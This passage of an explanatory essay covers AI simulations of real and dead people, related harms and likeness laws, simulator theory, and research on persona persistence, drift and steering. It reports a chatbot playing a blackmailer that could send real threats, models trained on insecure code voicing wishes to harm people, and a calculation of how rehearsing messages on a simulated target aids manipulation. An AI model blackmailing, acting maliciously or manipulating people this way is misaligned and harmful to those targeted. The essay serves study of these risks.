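*The Washington Post* reported the case that month. The bot's profile presented her as a video game journalist, perhaps because her uncle, Brian Crecente, is one. After he complained publicly, Character.AI removed the bot and said it broke the company's rules against impersonation.

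The bot was a very poor simulation of Jennifer Crecente. Its maker had no interview or diary to work from, and even the profession was wrong. The case therefore involves none of the risks of inferring too much from rich data, but a bot made from a name, a photograph and a few lines of description still caused her family great distress. The accuracy tests that researchers use for simulated people can't detect this kind of harm, and their results might even make a poor likeness seem harmless.

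Better material is easy to find for anyone who speaks in public. Park began his conversation on the Latent Space podcast by telling the story of his life, and noted that the hosts' opening question was the one his own interviewers ask. The episode lasts about 70 minutes and its transcript is online, so someone who wanted to simulate Park could paste the transcript into a prompt without asking him.

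### Simulations of the dead

Meredith Ringel Morris (a co-author of the Stanford studies) and Jed Brubaker examined simulations of the dead in *Generative Ghosts* (2024). They define a generative ghost as an AI agent that represents a dead person and can produce new statements, unlike a recording or an archive of letters. They expect such agents to comfort some mourners and preserve family knowledge, but also to prolong grief or expose secrets.

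Morris and Brubaker distinguish ghosts that people arrange for themselves from those that others make after a death. An early example of the second kind was a chatbot of Roman Mazurenko, who died in a traffic accident in Moscow in 2015. His friend Eugenia Kuyda collected thousands of lines of his messages from people who knew him, and her company used them to build the bot, which it released to the public in 2016. Some of his friends found it comforting, and others were disturbed by it. Mazurenko could not consent to being made into a chatbot, although his friends could choose whether to hand over their messages.

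Arranging a ghost in advance solves only part of this problem. Morris and Brubaker also discuss whether the ghost stays as the person was at death or continues to develop. Suppose a woman records 20 hours of interviews for her grandchildren and agrees to a ghost that follows the news. Ten years after her death, it recommends a candidate who was in primary school when she died. She consented to the ghost, but it is hard to say in what sense the recommendation is hers.

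The law often lets relatives decide for the dead, but relatives disagree, and some want the simulation for themselves. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* considers simulations of living, recently dead and historical people together, and argues for treating them as tools for particular contexts. Under this approach, a family could accept a simulation of a dead relative that tells stories at home but reject one that gives evidence about an inheritance.

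### Harms that have happened and harms people expect

AI-generated statements have already been falsely attributed to a real person. In April 2023, the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised its first interview with Michael Schumacher, the racing driver, who had not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. Readers learned only towards the end that an AI had produced the answers. The magazine's publisher apologized and dismissed the editor, and the family later received €200,000 in compensation. The answers were plain text about his health and family, so the deception did not require imitating his face or voice.

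Criminals have also used simulations of real people to commit fraud, but mostly by imitating faces and voices. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used deepfakes to impersonate his colleagues. The criminals needed convincing images more than detailed knowledge of anyone's opinions. A fraudster could combine a cloned voice with a text simulation of the same person to answer a suspicious relative's questions, but this is still mainly conjecture.

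How well it would work depends on who is listening. *Identity from the Outside* measures how hard it is to tell a clone from the original with

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × accuracy − 1|

where accuracy is how often a judge correctly tells the two apart. If a bank clerk is right 55 per cent of the time and a daughter 95 per cent, the same clone scores 0.90 with the clerk and 0.10 with the daughter. (These percentages are invented.) A researcher would report both numbers, while a fraudster would telephone the bank and keep the call short.

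Evidence on tailored persuasion is mixed. In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum for debate, without telling its members. For some replies, a model first guessed the other person's age, gender, politics and similar traits from their earlier posts. According to the draft results, these tailored replies changed people's minds about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for untailored ones. After the forum protested, the researchers did not publish the study. The experiment shows that people will profile strangers to persuade them, but gives little evidence that the profiling helped.

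A would-be persuader could go further and rehearse messages on a simulation of the target. Commercial panels already do this with groups, and Park told Sequoia Capital that he imagines clients testing 1,000 ideas on 1,000 subpopulations. With a single target, even a poor simulation could be useful if it tested enough messages. Suppose that its ratings correlate at *r* with how persuasive each message would really be for that person, and that both are normally distributed. Choosing the highest-rated of *n* messages then gives an expected improvement of

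improvement = r × m(n)

in standard deviations, where m(n) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws. This maximum is about 1.54 for 10 messages and 3.24 for 1,000. At a correlation of only 0.2, the improvement rises from 0.31 to 0.65 standard deviations. This is a calculation about a hypothetical simulation, and messages that a model writes for one person may differ too little for the choice to matter. Still, it suggests that a simulation too inaccurate for research could be accurate enough for manipulation.

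The last harm, loss of control over one's identity, is the hardest to measure. For *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships* (2023), Patrick Yung Kang Lee and colleagues presented 20 people with eight imagined scenarios. Participants feared that a clone might exploit or displace them, a reaction the researchers call "doppelganger-phobia". Some felt that a copy would threaten their sense of being one unique person, and others worried that people would become too attached to a clone of someone they knew.

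These reactions are to stories and come from a small sample, so they don't show how people would feel after living with a clone. The Crecente family's experience shows that at least some of the fear is justified, since they had to discover the bot themselves and then persuade a company to remove it.

### Disclosure and audit logs

The Smallville paper, published in 2023 before Park's team simulated real individuals, proposed that agents disclose that they are computer programs and that companies hosting them keep an audit log of inputs and outputs. Its main concerns were that people might become too attached to an agent or use one to deceive others.

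Disclosure protects the person talking to the simulation but does little for the person being simulated. A disclosure on the cover of *Die Aktuelle* would have helped the magazine's readers. Character.AI told its users that everything its characters said was made up, but that did not make the Jennifer Crecente bot acceptable to her father. Simile's clients know that they are questioning models, but the people whose data the models contain may not know what is happening.

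Disclosure may not stop listeners from treating a simulation's words as the person's own. In May 2025, an Arizona court watched a video simulating Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in 2021. The simulation said at the start that it was an AI version of Pelkey, and then forgave his killer. Pelkey's sister had written the words. The judge knew all this, but he praised the video and said he had heard the forgiveness. Pelkey's sister may well have judged his views correctly, but nobody could check.

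The Smallville paper also recommends preventing agents from behaving inappropriately, for example by returning a user's declaration of love. That is a good rule for a shop assistant in a game, but it would stop a simulation of someone's dead husband from saying "I love you", which was one of the things he said most often.

Audit logs are more useful to the person simulated, provided somebody can see them. In the Crecente case, a log could show who created the bot and what it told people, but her father found the bot through an alert. A commercial panel could let members inspect every question clients put to their simulations. This would be much better than a single consent form, though a complete record of someone's simulated answers about their health, money and politics would itself be very sensitive.

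Logs also depend on a host that keeps them. The Smallville paper acknowledges that logs can't directly prevent misuse, but adds that the time needed to build such an architecture may deter some people from running their own. That was plausible for a system with a memory stream, reflection and planning. The 2026 simulations of real people are single prompts, which anyone can run on a downloaded model with no outside host to log them.

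Limiting a simulation's lifespan would address some of the problems that disclosure and logs miss. *Identity from the Outside* describes a "delegate", a partial clone that does one task, hands over a short summary and then ends. A panel member could authorize a simulation of herself for one study of banking apps. The company would find it less profitable than a simulation it could question for years, but she would have a much better idea of what she was agreeing to.

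### What likeness laws cover

Most new laws against digital impersonation respond to fake songs, advertisements and videos, so they protect faces and voices. The table uses the texts that lawmakers passed or published in 2024 and 2025, except for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The versions of the American NO FAKES bill and the Danish likeness law used here were still proposals.

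| Law or bill | What it protects | Does it cover a text-only simulation of someone's views? |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES bill (US), 2025 version | A person's voice and visual likeness | No |
| California's digital replica laws, 2024 | Performers' and dead celebrities' voices and visual likenesses | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, 2024 | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | Only through some uses of the name or photograph |
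| Denmark's proposal, 2025 | Physical characteristics such as appearance and voice | No |
| GDPR (EU) | Information about an identifiable living person | Probably |

The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a right to control highly realistic digital replicas of themselves, and the right could pass to their heirs. But it defines a replica by its voice or appearance, so it would not cover text. If *Die Aktuelle* had published its invented interview in New York, the Schumacher family would still have had to rely on older laws, such as defamation law, to challenge the text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

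Some state laws, including Tennessee's and an older California statute on advertising and merchandise, also protect names, usually against commercial use. They might apply to a company that sells conversations with a bot that uses a real person's name. They offer little protection to a panel member whose simulation has no name, even if it reproduces her opinions in detail.

A 2024 California law makes certain contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable if they lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate them. The law covers only replicas of a voice or likeness, but its standard for consent would be useful for simulated opinions too. It would make it difficult to collect 15 minutes of someone's answers and reuse them for any question a client might have.

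The Danish government published its proposal in mid-2025, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. It would let people object when someone shares a realistic digital imitation of them without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. Like the American bill, it was written to address deepfakes, so it would not cover a chatbot that reproduces a Danish politician's opinions in writing.

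European data protection law is more promising because it doesn't depend on a likeness. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's highest court held in 2017 that this can include opinions and assessments about them. A prediction that a named woman opposes abortion would therefore probably count as personal data, even if it is wrong. Data about political opinions, religious beliefs and health gets extra protection. The law still applies if the company replaces her name with a code but can still identify her.

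She could then ask the company what data it holds about her, demand corrections or withdraw consent, and in many cases have the data deleted. The law has exceptions, including one that can limit deletion when erasing the data would seriously impair research. It also doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so it wouldn't normally stop someone from simulating an ex-partner at home. No court has settled how a right to correction applies to a model that may give a different answer each time.

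The GDPR also doesn't protect the dead, although member states can add their own rules. Denmark's data protection act protects people's data for ten years after death, but the bot of Jennifer Crecente appeared 18 years after hers.

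## The simulator theory of language models

Simulator theory distinguishes a language model, which continues text, from the characters that appear in the text, and it assigns beliefs and goals to the characters. If a chatbot playing a dead man writes something cruel, the man did not say it, and according to the theory, it would also be misleading to attribute the remark to the model.

The main statement of simulator theory is *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted in September 2022 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. At the time, janus was at Conjecture, an AI safety company, which also published the essay on its website.

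### A rule and what it brings about

In the 2010s, people who worried about advanced AI mostly discussed a few imagined designs. The blogger Scott Alexander describes three of them in *Janus' Simulators* (2023). An agent pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle answers questions. janus argued that GPT-3 fit none of these designs.

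A base model gives likely continuations, whereas an oracle is supposed to give true answers. A question on a forum often gets a wrong answer or a joke, so the model may continue it with one. Alexander retells janus's story of a user who got a poor answer, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer, which made the prompt the beginning of a different document.

janus proposed a new category, the simulator. As a program draws one token after another and adds each to the text, the text keeps changing while the model stays the same. janus compares the model to the laws of physics and the text to events that follow those laws. Another comparison is with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider crawls across the grid, but the rules themselves don't crawl anywhere. In janus's terms, the glider is a simulacrum,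 and so is anything that a model's text brings about, such as a person, a quarrel or a storm.

When GPT-3 does badly on a test, janus would say that one prompt produced a test-taker who failed, and that another prompt might produce a better one. On this view, the test-taker's failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, just as a student's failure doesn't reflect on the laws of physics. This matters to anyone who tests simulated people, because a poor persona prompt can make a capable model look incapable.

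janus admits that the analogy is imperfect. A student's knowledge of chemistry is in her brain, not in the laws of physics. A simulated student may begin as two lines of text, so most of her chemistry has to come from the model's training. The "laws" therefore contribute much more to this character than physics alone contributes to a real student.

### Why the model does not share a character's goals

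Suppose a base model continues a story about a jewel thief and a detective. It writes the thief's plan and the detective's trap, and if most such stories end in an arrest, it will probably write the arrest. The thief wants to escape, but nothing in the model's training favours his escape.

janus calls the general principle the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. A better predictor need not produce cleverer characters, and it should also be better at imitating foolish ones.

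One might still suspect that the model has a goal of its own, which is to predict text correctly. An agent with that goal could make its task easier by steering every conversation towards dull, repetitive text. janus replies that pre-training gives a model no reason to do so. The model predicts the next token of text that already exists, and its own predictions never become part of that text. The penalty for each prediction is

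loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token).

Suppose people continue a certain passage with A 70 per cent of the time and with B otherwise. If the model gives A a probability of *p*, its average loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives A a probability of p = 0.7. It is 1.39 when p = 0.99. Pre-training therefore teaches the model to give the less common continuations some probability too.

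The argument is about what training rewards. It doesn't settle what a trained network does internally, which janus lists as an open question. The essay claims that the text develops step by step, but some readers took it to make the stronger claim that a model works by running a miniature person, thought by thought.

The stronger reading is also implausible. A web page might list a large number followed by its two prime factors. Its author could choose the factors first and multiply them, but a model that has seen only the product would have to factorize it to predict what comes next, which is much harder than multiplying. "Predictor" is a less misleading word for how a model produces a single token, though "simulation" suits the text it produces over many tokens.

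### Earlier writing on branching text

The idea is older than the essay. Shortly after GPT-3's release in 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers compared the model to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, and janus quotes this remark.

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes language models as "multiverse generators". A writer can sample several continuations of a sentence and then continue each one, so that the text grows into a tree. Reynolds and McDonell built a writing tool for exploring such trees with GPT-3. They also distinguish events that are still undecided in a story, such as the result of a coin toss that a character is about to make, from facts that are already fixed but that the text hasn't revealed, such as the contents of a sealed letter she is holding. A model handles both in the same way, by sampling the next token.

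janus's blog post "Language models are multiverse generators", also from 2021, shares its title with a section of that paper. According to *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, a short recommendation on LessWrong, the post compares a model to the laws that drive a branching quantum multiverse, and introduces Loom, a tool for exploring a model's possible continuations.

The theory grew more out of extended use of language models than out of experiments. janus reports using GPT-3 to simulate processes that ran for up to hundreds of pages. In *Language Ex Machina*, janus recalls that generating the document's many branches with a base model helped form ideas central to the simulator essays. Long practice with one model is a good source of hypotheses, but it can't show how widely they hold.

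### Two academic versions

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, makes a narrower claim in "Language Models as Agent Models" (2022). A model's training text comes from many authors with different beliefs and aims, which the model never observes directly. Andreas argues that a model can infer what sort of author probably wrote a passage. It represents some of that author's properties internally, and these representations affect the text it produces next much as a real author's intentions would.

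One of Andreas's examples is a model that OpenAI researchers trained on Amazon reviews in 2017. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and the researchers could make the model write praise or complaints by fixing that unit's value. *Simulators* has little evidence of this kind about a model's internal workings. But a unit that tracks satisfaction captures much less than a whole character, and Andreas presents such representations as partial and unreliable.

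Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) are closer to janus, whose essay they cite. Their article presents the theory to academic readers but doesn't independently confirm it, because two of the three also wrote the multiverse paper. They define the simulator as the model together with the procedure that draws tokens from it, whereas janus usually means the model alone.

"Role Play with Large Language Models" recommends describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can use ordinary psychological words for the character without applying them to the model. If a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, one can say that it is playing a frightened character. The paper doesn't present this as reassuring, since a chatbot with access to email that plays a blackmailer can send a real threat.

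### The twenty-questions example

Shanahan and colleagues explain their view with a guessing game. A chatbot "thinks of" an object and the user asks yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the model can't store a choice outside the text. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

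In the invented example below, the model answers as if it had five objects in mind. The user learns that the object is not an animal and that people use it in sport.

| Object | At the start | After "not an animal" | After "used in sport" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Parrot | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Teapot | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Tennis ball | 20% | 40% | 67% |
| Football | 10% | 20% | 33% |

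If the user gives up now, the chatbot names the tennis ball two times in three and the football otherwise.

A user who played only once couldn't tell this from an honest game. Someone who secretly chose an object with the probabilities in the first column would give these answers and reveal the tennis ball in 20 per cent of games. So would the model, since 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.67 ≈ 0.2. The difference appears only when the user regenerates the last reply. Real models are less consistent than this and may give a set of answers that no object fits.

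Shanahan and colleagues think of characters in the same way. At any point, many different speakers could have produced the conversation so far, and the model continues as if it held them in superposition:

P(next words) = Σ P(character | text so far) × P(next words | character, text so far)

Suppose that an anonymous reply on a health forum has a 90 per cent chance of coming from a nurse and a 10 per cent chance of coming from a troll. The nurse's next sentence is an insult 1 per cent of the time and the troll's 50 per cent of the time. The probability of an insult is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. If the model generates one, the chance that the speaker is a troll rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.059, or about 85 per cent. The next sentence will probably be hostile too, so a single unlikely insult can lead the model to write as the troll for the rest of the conversation.

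The term "superposition" comes from quantum physics, but ordinary probability is enough here. The formula describes the model's output and doesn't imply that the network contains a list of characters.

A program can avoid the problem in the guessing game by having the model write down an object at the start and including that note, hidden from the user, in every later prompt.

### Whether a tuned assistant is still a simulator

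janus posted *Simulators* almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the theory fits base models best. In later stages of training, a model typically generates whole replies, and the training makes the ones that score well more likely. The argument from the loss function no longer applies, because the model's own output now has consequences for it. As the survey experiments found, tuned models also tend to give a narrower range of answers. Critics can reasonably doubt that such a model is still a neutral simulator, which would play any character that the text called for.

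The usual reply is that the assistant is itself a character. Alexander describes tuning as rewarding good characters and punishing bad ones until the model "only ever simulates one character", the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, which introduces a collection of articles based on janus's ideas, is more cautious and reserves "simulator" for adequately trained base models. It applies "multiverse generator" to language models in general.

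The earlier formula for tuning with a penalty gives the reply some support. It multiplies an answer's old probability by e^(reward ÷ β), much as Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the weight of new evidence. In this sense, a tuned model resembles a base model that has received strong evidence about who is speaking. The strength of that evidence depends on β. In the earlier example, a β of 1 would make the preferred answer only 1.6 times as likely as its rival, while a β of 0.1 counts the same evidence ten times and makes the answer 148 times as likely. Evidence that strong can eliminate nearly every other character. Real training may also stop well before it reaches the result the formula describes.

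Alexander's "one character" is an exaggeration, since tuned models have played the residents of Smallville and more than a thousand real Americans. But the models passed on some of their own manners to the people they played, manners that a neutral simulator would not have. A wife in Smallville greeted her husband like a business contact, and the models in the ANIMASK experiment held back where the character as written would have pressed on.

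Defenders of the theory could say that those manners come from the Assistant showing through the other roles. But if they can attribute any behaviour to some character, no observation could count against the theory. It becomes testable if it predicts, for example, that a habit trained into the Assistant will fade when the prompt clearly calls for a different character. If the habit persists in every role, the training has probably changed the simulator as well as the Assistant.

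### Two meanings of "simulacra"

*Social Simulacra*, the paper on SimReddit, appeared in August 2022, a few weeks before *Simulators*, and uses "simulacrum" differently, to mean a populated prototype of a community. Park and colleagues write of a simulacrum that "generates thousands of synthetic users", whereas for janus the simulator generates the users, who are themselves the simulacra. Layla Li, who is a member of a simulacrum in *Social Simulacra*, would therefore be a simulacrum herself in janus's terms. The Smallville paper came closer to janus's usage in 2023, when its subtitle, "Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior", applied the word to individual characters.

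"Simulacrum" is Latin for a likeness or image. The French philosopher Jean Baudrillard gave the word its modern associations in *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). In the book, which janus quotes, it can mean a copy without an original. That meaning fits Layla and her forum, which never existed, better than it fits a simulation of a real person.

*Social Simulacra* appeared in August and the essay in September, so the paper couldn't have taken the word "simulacra" from the essay, but the essay could have taken it from the paper. janus recalls that the name "simulators" came naturally after hours of using GPT, but that account doesn't cover "simulacra". In a note later added to the essay, janus called *Social Simulacra* the first published work they had seen that discusses GPT "in the simulator ontology", meaning in terms of a simulator and what it simulates. janus acknowledges the similarity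 there but doesn't name the paper as a source.

Park and colleagues present their technique as an extension of design prototyping, and they don't need a general theory of what a language model is. They write of a "multiverse" of possible outcomes, an image Reynolds and McDonell had used the year before in a paper for a workshop on user interfaces, in the same broad field. Park and colleagues may have come across it there, but one popular word is weak evidence that they did. A missing acknowledgement wouldn't prove that they had never seen the paper, since people often pick up a word without remembering where.

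## Is the character in the architecture or in the prompt?

An engineer would describe Isabella Rodriguez, the cafe worker in Smallville, as a system. Her memories, conclusions and plans persist from one moment to the next, and the software calls the language model as a component whenever it needs a sentence or a decision. A simulator theorist would describe her as a pattern that the model produces when it continues a certain kind of text, and would say that the software only writes better prompts.

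Park and colleagues lean towards the first account. They write that the invitations, decorations and dates in Smallville "were initiated by the agent architecture". But they also describe the architecture as finding and combining information "to condition the language model's output", and a simulator theorist could accept that description unchanged.

The two sides agree on the mechanism, which has three steps:

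1. prompt = select(record, situation)
2. behaviour is drawn from P(behaviour | prompt)
3. new record = update(record, behaviour, events)

The language model generates text from a prompt, and the scaffold selects what goes into the prompt and updates the agent's record. In the architecture account, Isabella is the record together with the software that maintains it, while in the prompt account she is what the model produces from her prompts. Observing her behavior can't settle which account is right, so researchers have to change one part of the system while keeping the others fixed.

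### What each account predicts

The table gives the predictions of each account in its strong form.

| Change | If the character is a system | If the character is a pattern in text |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model, keep the memory | Isabella survives, perhaps with different turns of phrase | A different character inherits her biography |
| Wipe the memory, keep the description | Most of Isabella is gone | Someone with her temperament remains, without her past |
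| Put the whole record in one prompt | She loses something, because nothing selects her memories or draws conclusions from them | She loses nothing, because all the text is there |
| Let a conversation run for hours | Her stored record keeps her steady | New text gradually outweighs her description, and she changes |

The best-known experiments don't show whether the character is in the architecture or in the prompt. In the 2023 ablations, characters became less believable when they lost access to their memories, so the architecture clearly matters for coherence over time. But removing memories also removes text from the prompt, and a simulator theorist would expect that to make the answers worse.

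The simulations of 1,052 real people support the second account on the third row of the table, since each works from a single prompt. However, each only answers questions and never goes through a simulated day that it would later have to remember.

### Exchanging memories

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by moving memories from one simulated person to another. Their world has 50 agents with no assigned task, which can post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. Each agent has a fixed persona prompt and writes its own memories.

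In one run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They later put its memories into copies of 20 ordinary agents and ordinary agents' memories into copies of it, then gave all the copies a set of personality tests. The scores below measure distance from the centre of the ordinary agents, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

| Persona | Memories | Average distance |
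|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

An ordinary agent's score moves 59 per cent of the way from 0.19 to the authoritarian's 0.90 when it receives the authoritarian's memories, and 53 per cent of the way when it receives the authoritarian's persona instead. Such an even split is not what we would expect if character were entirely in the architecture or entirely in the prompt.

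However, an authoritarian character wrote the memories, so they probably carry its opinions and tone as well as events, and moving them may also move part of its persona. All 20 pairs involve the same authoritarian agent, and a milder character's memories might have less influence.

The researchers then swapped the memories and conversation histories of two sociable agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, kept their personas the same, and restarted the world. Jacquelynn sent other agents 1,148 messages in 24 hours with Leonard's records, compared with 53 with her own. More than a third of the 1,148 went to Leonard's regular contacts. Mary Taylor, his closest contact, stopped writing to his account and sent 30 messages to Jacquelynn's. She sent Leonard 574 when nothing was changed, so the friendship transferred only partly.

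Another exchange of records had more lopsided results. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by the end of the original run. An ordinary agent given its records did nothing for 24 hours, but took 49 actions with its own records. The authoritarian persona took only four actions with the ordinary agent's records. Alisch and colleagues conclude that live behaviour follows the records, and the text that each agent generated before acting supports them. But the authoritarian agent's four actions were much closer to its earlier silence than to the ordinary agent's 49.

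These results suggest that stored history shapes the character more than the persona prompt does. A simulator theorist can point out that both are text in the model's context window, but that account doesn't predict which text will have more influence.

The same study also ran the world ten times with the same personas and empty memories, which is close to wiping the agents' memories. Twenty-three pairs of agents became regular contacts in at least four of the ten runs, compared with about 12 expected from how sociable each agent was. Some of a character's preferences in company therefore return without any memory of earlier friendships. This held for only one combination of model and personas. With the same personas on Llama 4 Scout, no pair recurred that often.

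### Changing the model

Replacing the model can change how the whole society behaves. Alisch and colleagues ran the same personas and software with four models and counted how many of the 49 other agents each agent stayed in regular contact with. The average was 2.6 with Llama 4 Scout, 3.2 with Qwen3.5, 23 with GLM-4.5-Air and 39 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An agent in regular contact with 39 others seems to be a different social character from one in contact with three, although reading someone's posts counts as contact, so these aren't all friendships. Both the model and the personas affect the number of contacts. With Qwen3.5, switching to personas based on real survey respondents raised the average from 3.2 to about 13.

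Those runs used a different model from the start. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, examined what happens when a company moves an existing agent to another model, as companies often do when a provider retires the old one. They wrote a persona for a rule-abiding office assistant and three memories of resisting pressure, such as refusing a manager's request to skip a check. They gave these to three models and tested each in 96 workplace scenarios, most of which included pressure to break a rule. The table shows how often each model still followed the rules at the end.

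| Model | Without the persona and memories | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% |

The same few paragraphs of persona moved Gemma from last place to first but had no detectable effect on the other two models, so a persona's effect depends on the model. Telling the models that their "backend infrastructure" had changed but their identity was the same also made no detectable difference.

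With the persona and memories in place, Gemma's rate of rule-breaking differed from GLM's by 3.3 percentage points and from DeepSeek's by 2.5, though the 2.5-point difference is barely distinguishable from chance. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, which Kang and colleagues count as a preserved identity. That reading is generous, because two assistants can break the rules equally often in quite different situations. Following rules is also only a small part of anyone's character. The memories, moreover, were invented for the models and not written by any of them.

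Before the scenarios, the researchers asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and every model promised strong compliance in every run. This bears directly on the Smallville interviews, because researchers who change a character's model and then only interview it could easily conclude that nothing has changed.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that switching models during a conversation replaces one mind with another. As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for every token, and only a model with the same weights can use them. If a model is replaced partway through a line that it was going to end with "rabbit", the new model receives the words so far but not the internal state that was leading to "rabbit".

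The argument may lead to an implausible conclusion about a character like Isabella. Smallville's software builds a fresh prompt for each decision, so the model's internal state doesn't carry over from one decision to the next, even when the model stays the same. If she needs an unbroken internal state to remain one character, she is a different character at each decision.

### An agent that kept its history and lost its name

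*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an agent that kept its conversation history but lost its persona prompt. The agent, Paul, was a personal assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord. When the user greeted it one day in February 2026, it referred to Paul as someone else and claimed that it had no direct access to Discord.

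The cause was a software fault. The software included Paul's persona only on the first turn of a session, in the system prompt, a block of instructions that developers train models to prioritize. On every later turn, the model received the whole conversation without the persona.

Fraile Navarro recreated the fault with the same model. Without the persona prompt, the model showed at least one sign of failure, such as treating Paul as a third party, in 37 of 40 sessions. With the prompt on every turn, it showed none in 20 sessions. Putting the persona back before the test message prevented the problem in all ten sessions where this was tried.

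Conversation could sometimes maintain the Paul character without the prompt. None of 20 sessions failed when the user and agent had just had an exchange rich in details about Paul, but all ten failed when a single heartbeat request replaced that exchange. The two exchanges differed in both content and sender, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

The loss could also be invisible. When the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, the ten agents without the prompt showed no confusion about who they were. When asked who was speaking, all ten said Claude. Claude is both the model's usual identity and the one the surrounding software gives it, so the experiment can't show which of the two replaced Paul.

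Neither account easily explains why Paul disappeared. His records were intact, so the stored history was not enough to make the character. That history also contained plenty of text about Paul, which should have been enough for the model to continue as him, according to a simple version of simulator theory. Fraile Navarro distinguishes an identity that the context represents from the one that the model enacts, much as an author can have several people in mind but write "I" for only one of them.

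### Characters inside the model

Researchers can also observe and alter characters inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. According to the summary by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) in *The Assistant Axis*, Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) found that character traits can correspond to directions in these numbers. It also found that further training can push a model's character along these directions, often unexpectedly.

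Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates the Assistant from everyone else. They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then calculated

Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations in the other roles.

A model's position along this axis shows how much it is behaving like the Assistant. In all three models, the axis was close to the main dimension along which the roles differed.

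Shifting the activations along the axis changes the character. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they kept the scaffold and the prompt the same but shifted its activations away from the Assistant, it said that it was born in São Paulo. A full description of a character therefore has to include the state of the model as well as the scaffold and the prompt.

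The axis does little to identify which character has replaced the Assistant. An angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the Assistant, although the demon is more likely to give harmful answers.

These directions seem to come largely from pre-training. When the base version of Gemma 2 processed answers written by the tuned version, the main differences between roles looked nearly the same in both versions. This supports the view that a base model already distinguishes many kinds of people, although recognizing a character in a text is easier than playing one.

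Marks and colleagues similarly report that artificially activating the features that are active when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people can make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too. Training a model on one kind of act can also change its broader character. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests have later expressed a wish to harm people, but models don't become broadly malicious if the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that unrequested sabotage is evidence of a malicious character, while following an odd request is not.

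A developer could change all 25 residents of Smallville at once by retraining the model, without editing their memories or descriptions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, since a model might also have goals that belong to none of its characters.

### What happens in long conversations

Persona drift is a gradual departure from an assigned character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which models drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation is that as the conversation grows, the persona prompt becomes a smaller share of the text and has less influence on the next word. This matches the second account's prediction, but the eight-round result comes from LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023.

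Newer models vary a great deal in how far they drift from their usual assistant manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured this drift in 23 models during a very long programming session. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average drift ranged from slightly below zero to 0.83 points across models.

Length alone doesn't explain drift, either. Paul was about as likely to fail after one heartbeat as after 15. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or probed their self-awareness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from its previous reply. Apparently gradual drift may often come from a series of similar messages that each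 have much the same effect.

Most of these studies measure how a model stops behaving like an assistant, but designers of simulated people more often struggle to make it stop. Isabella's growing enthusiasm for other people's ideas probably came from the assistant's habit of agreeing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) suggests that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever manner its training reinforced most. This might explain Isabella's drift, since Smallville's residents talked mainly to one another, but nobody has tested it there.

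Lu and colleagues kept models near the Assistant persona by limiting how far their activations could move, which cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60 per cent. The same limit would presumably make Isabella more like a chatbot, so she would need one built around her own character.

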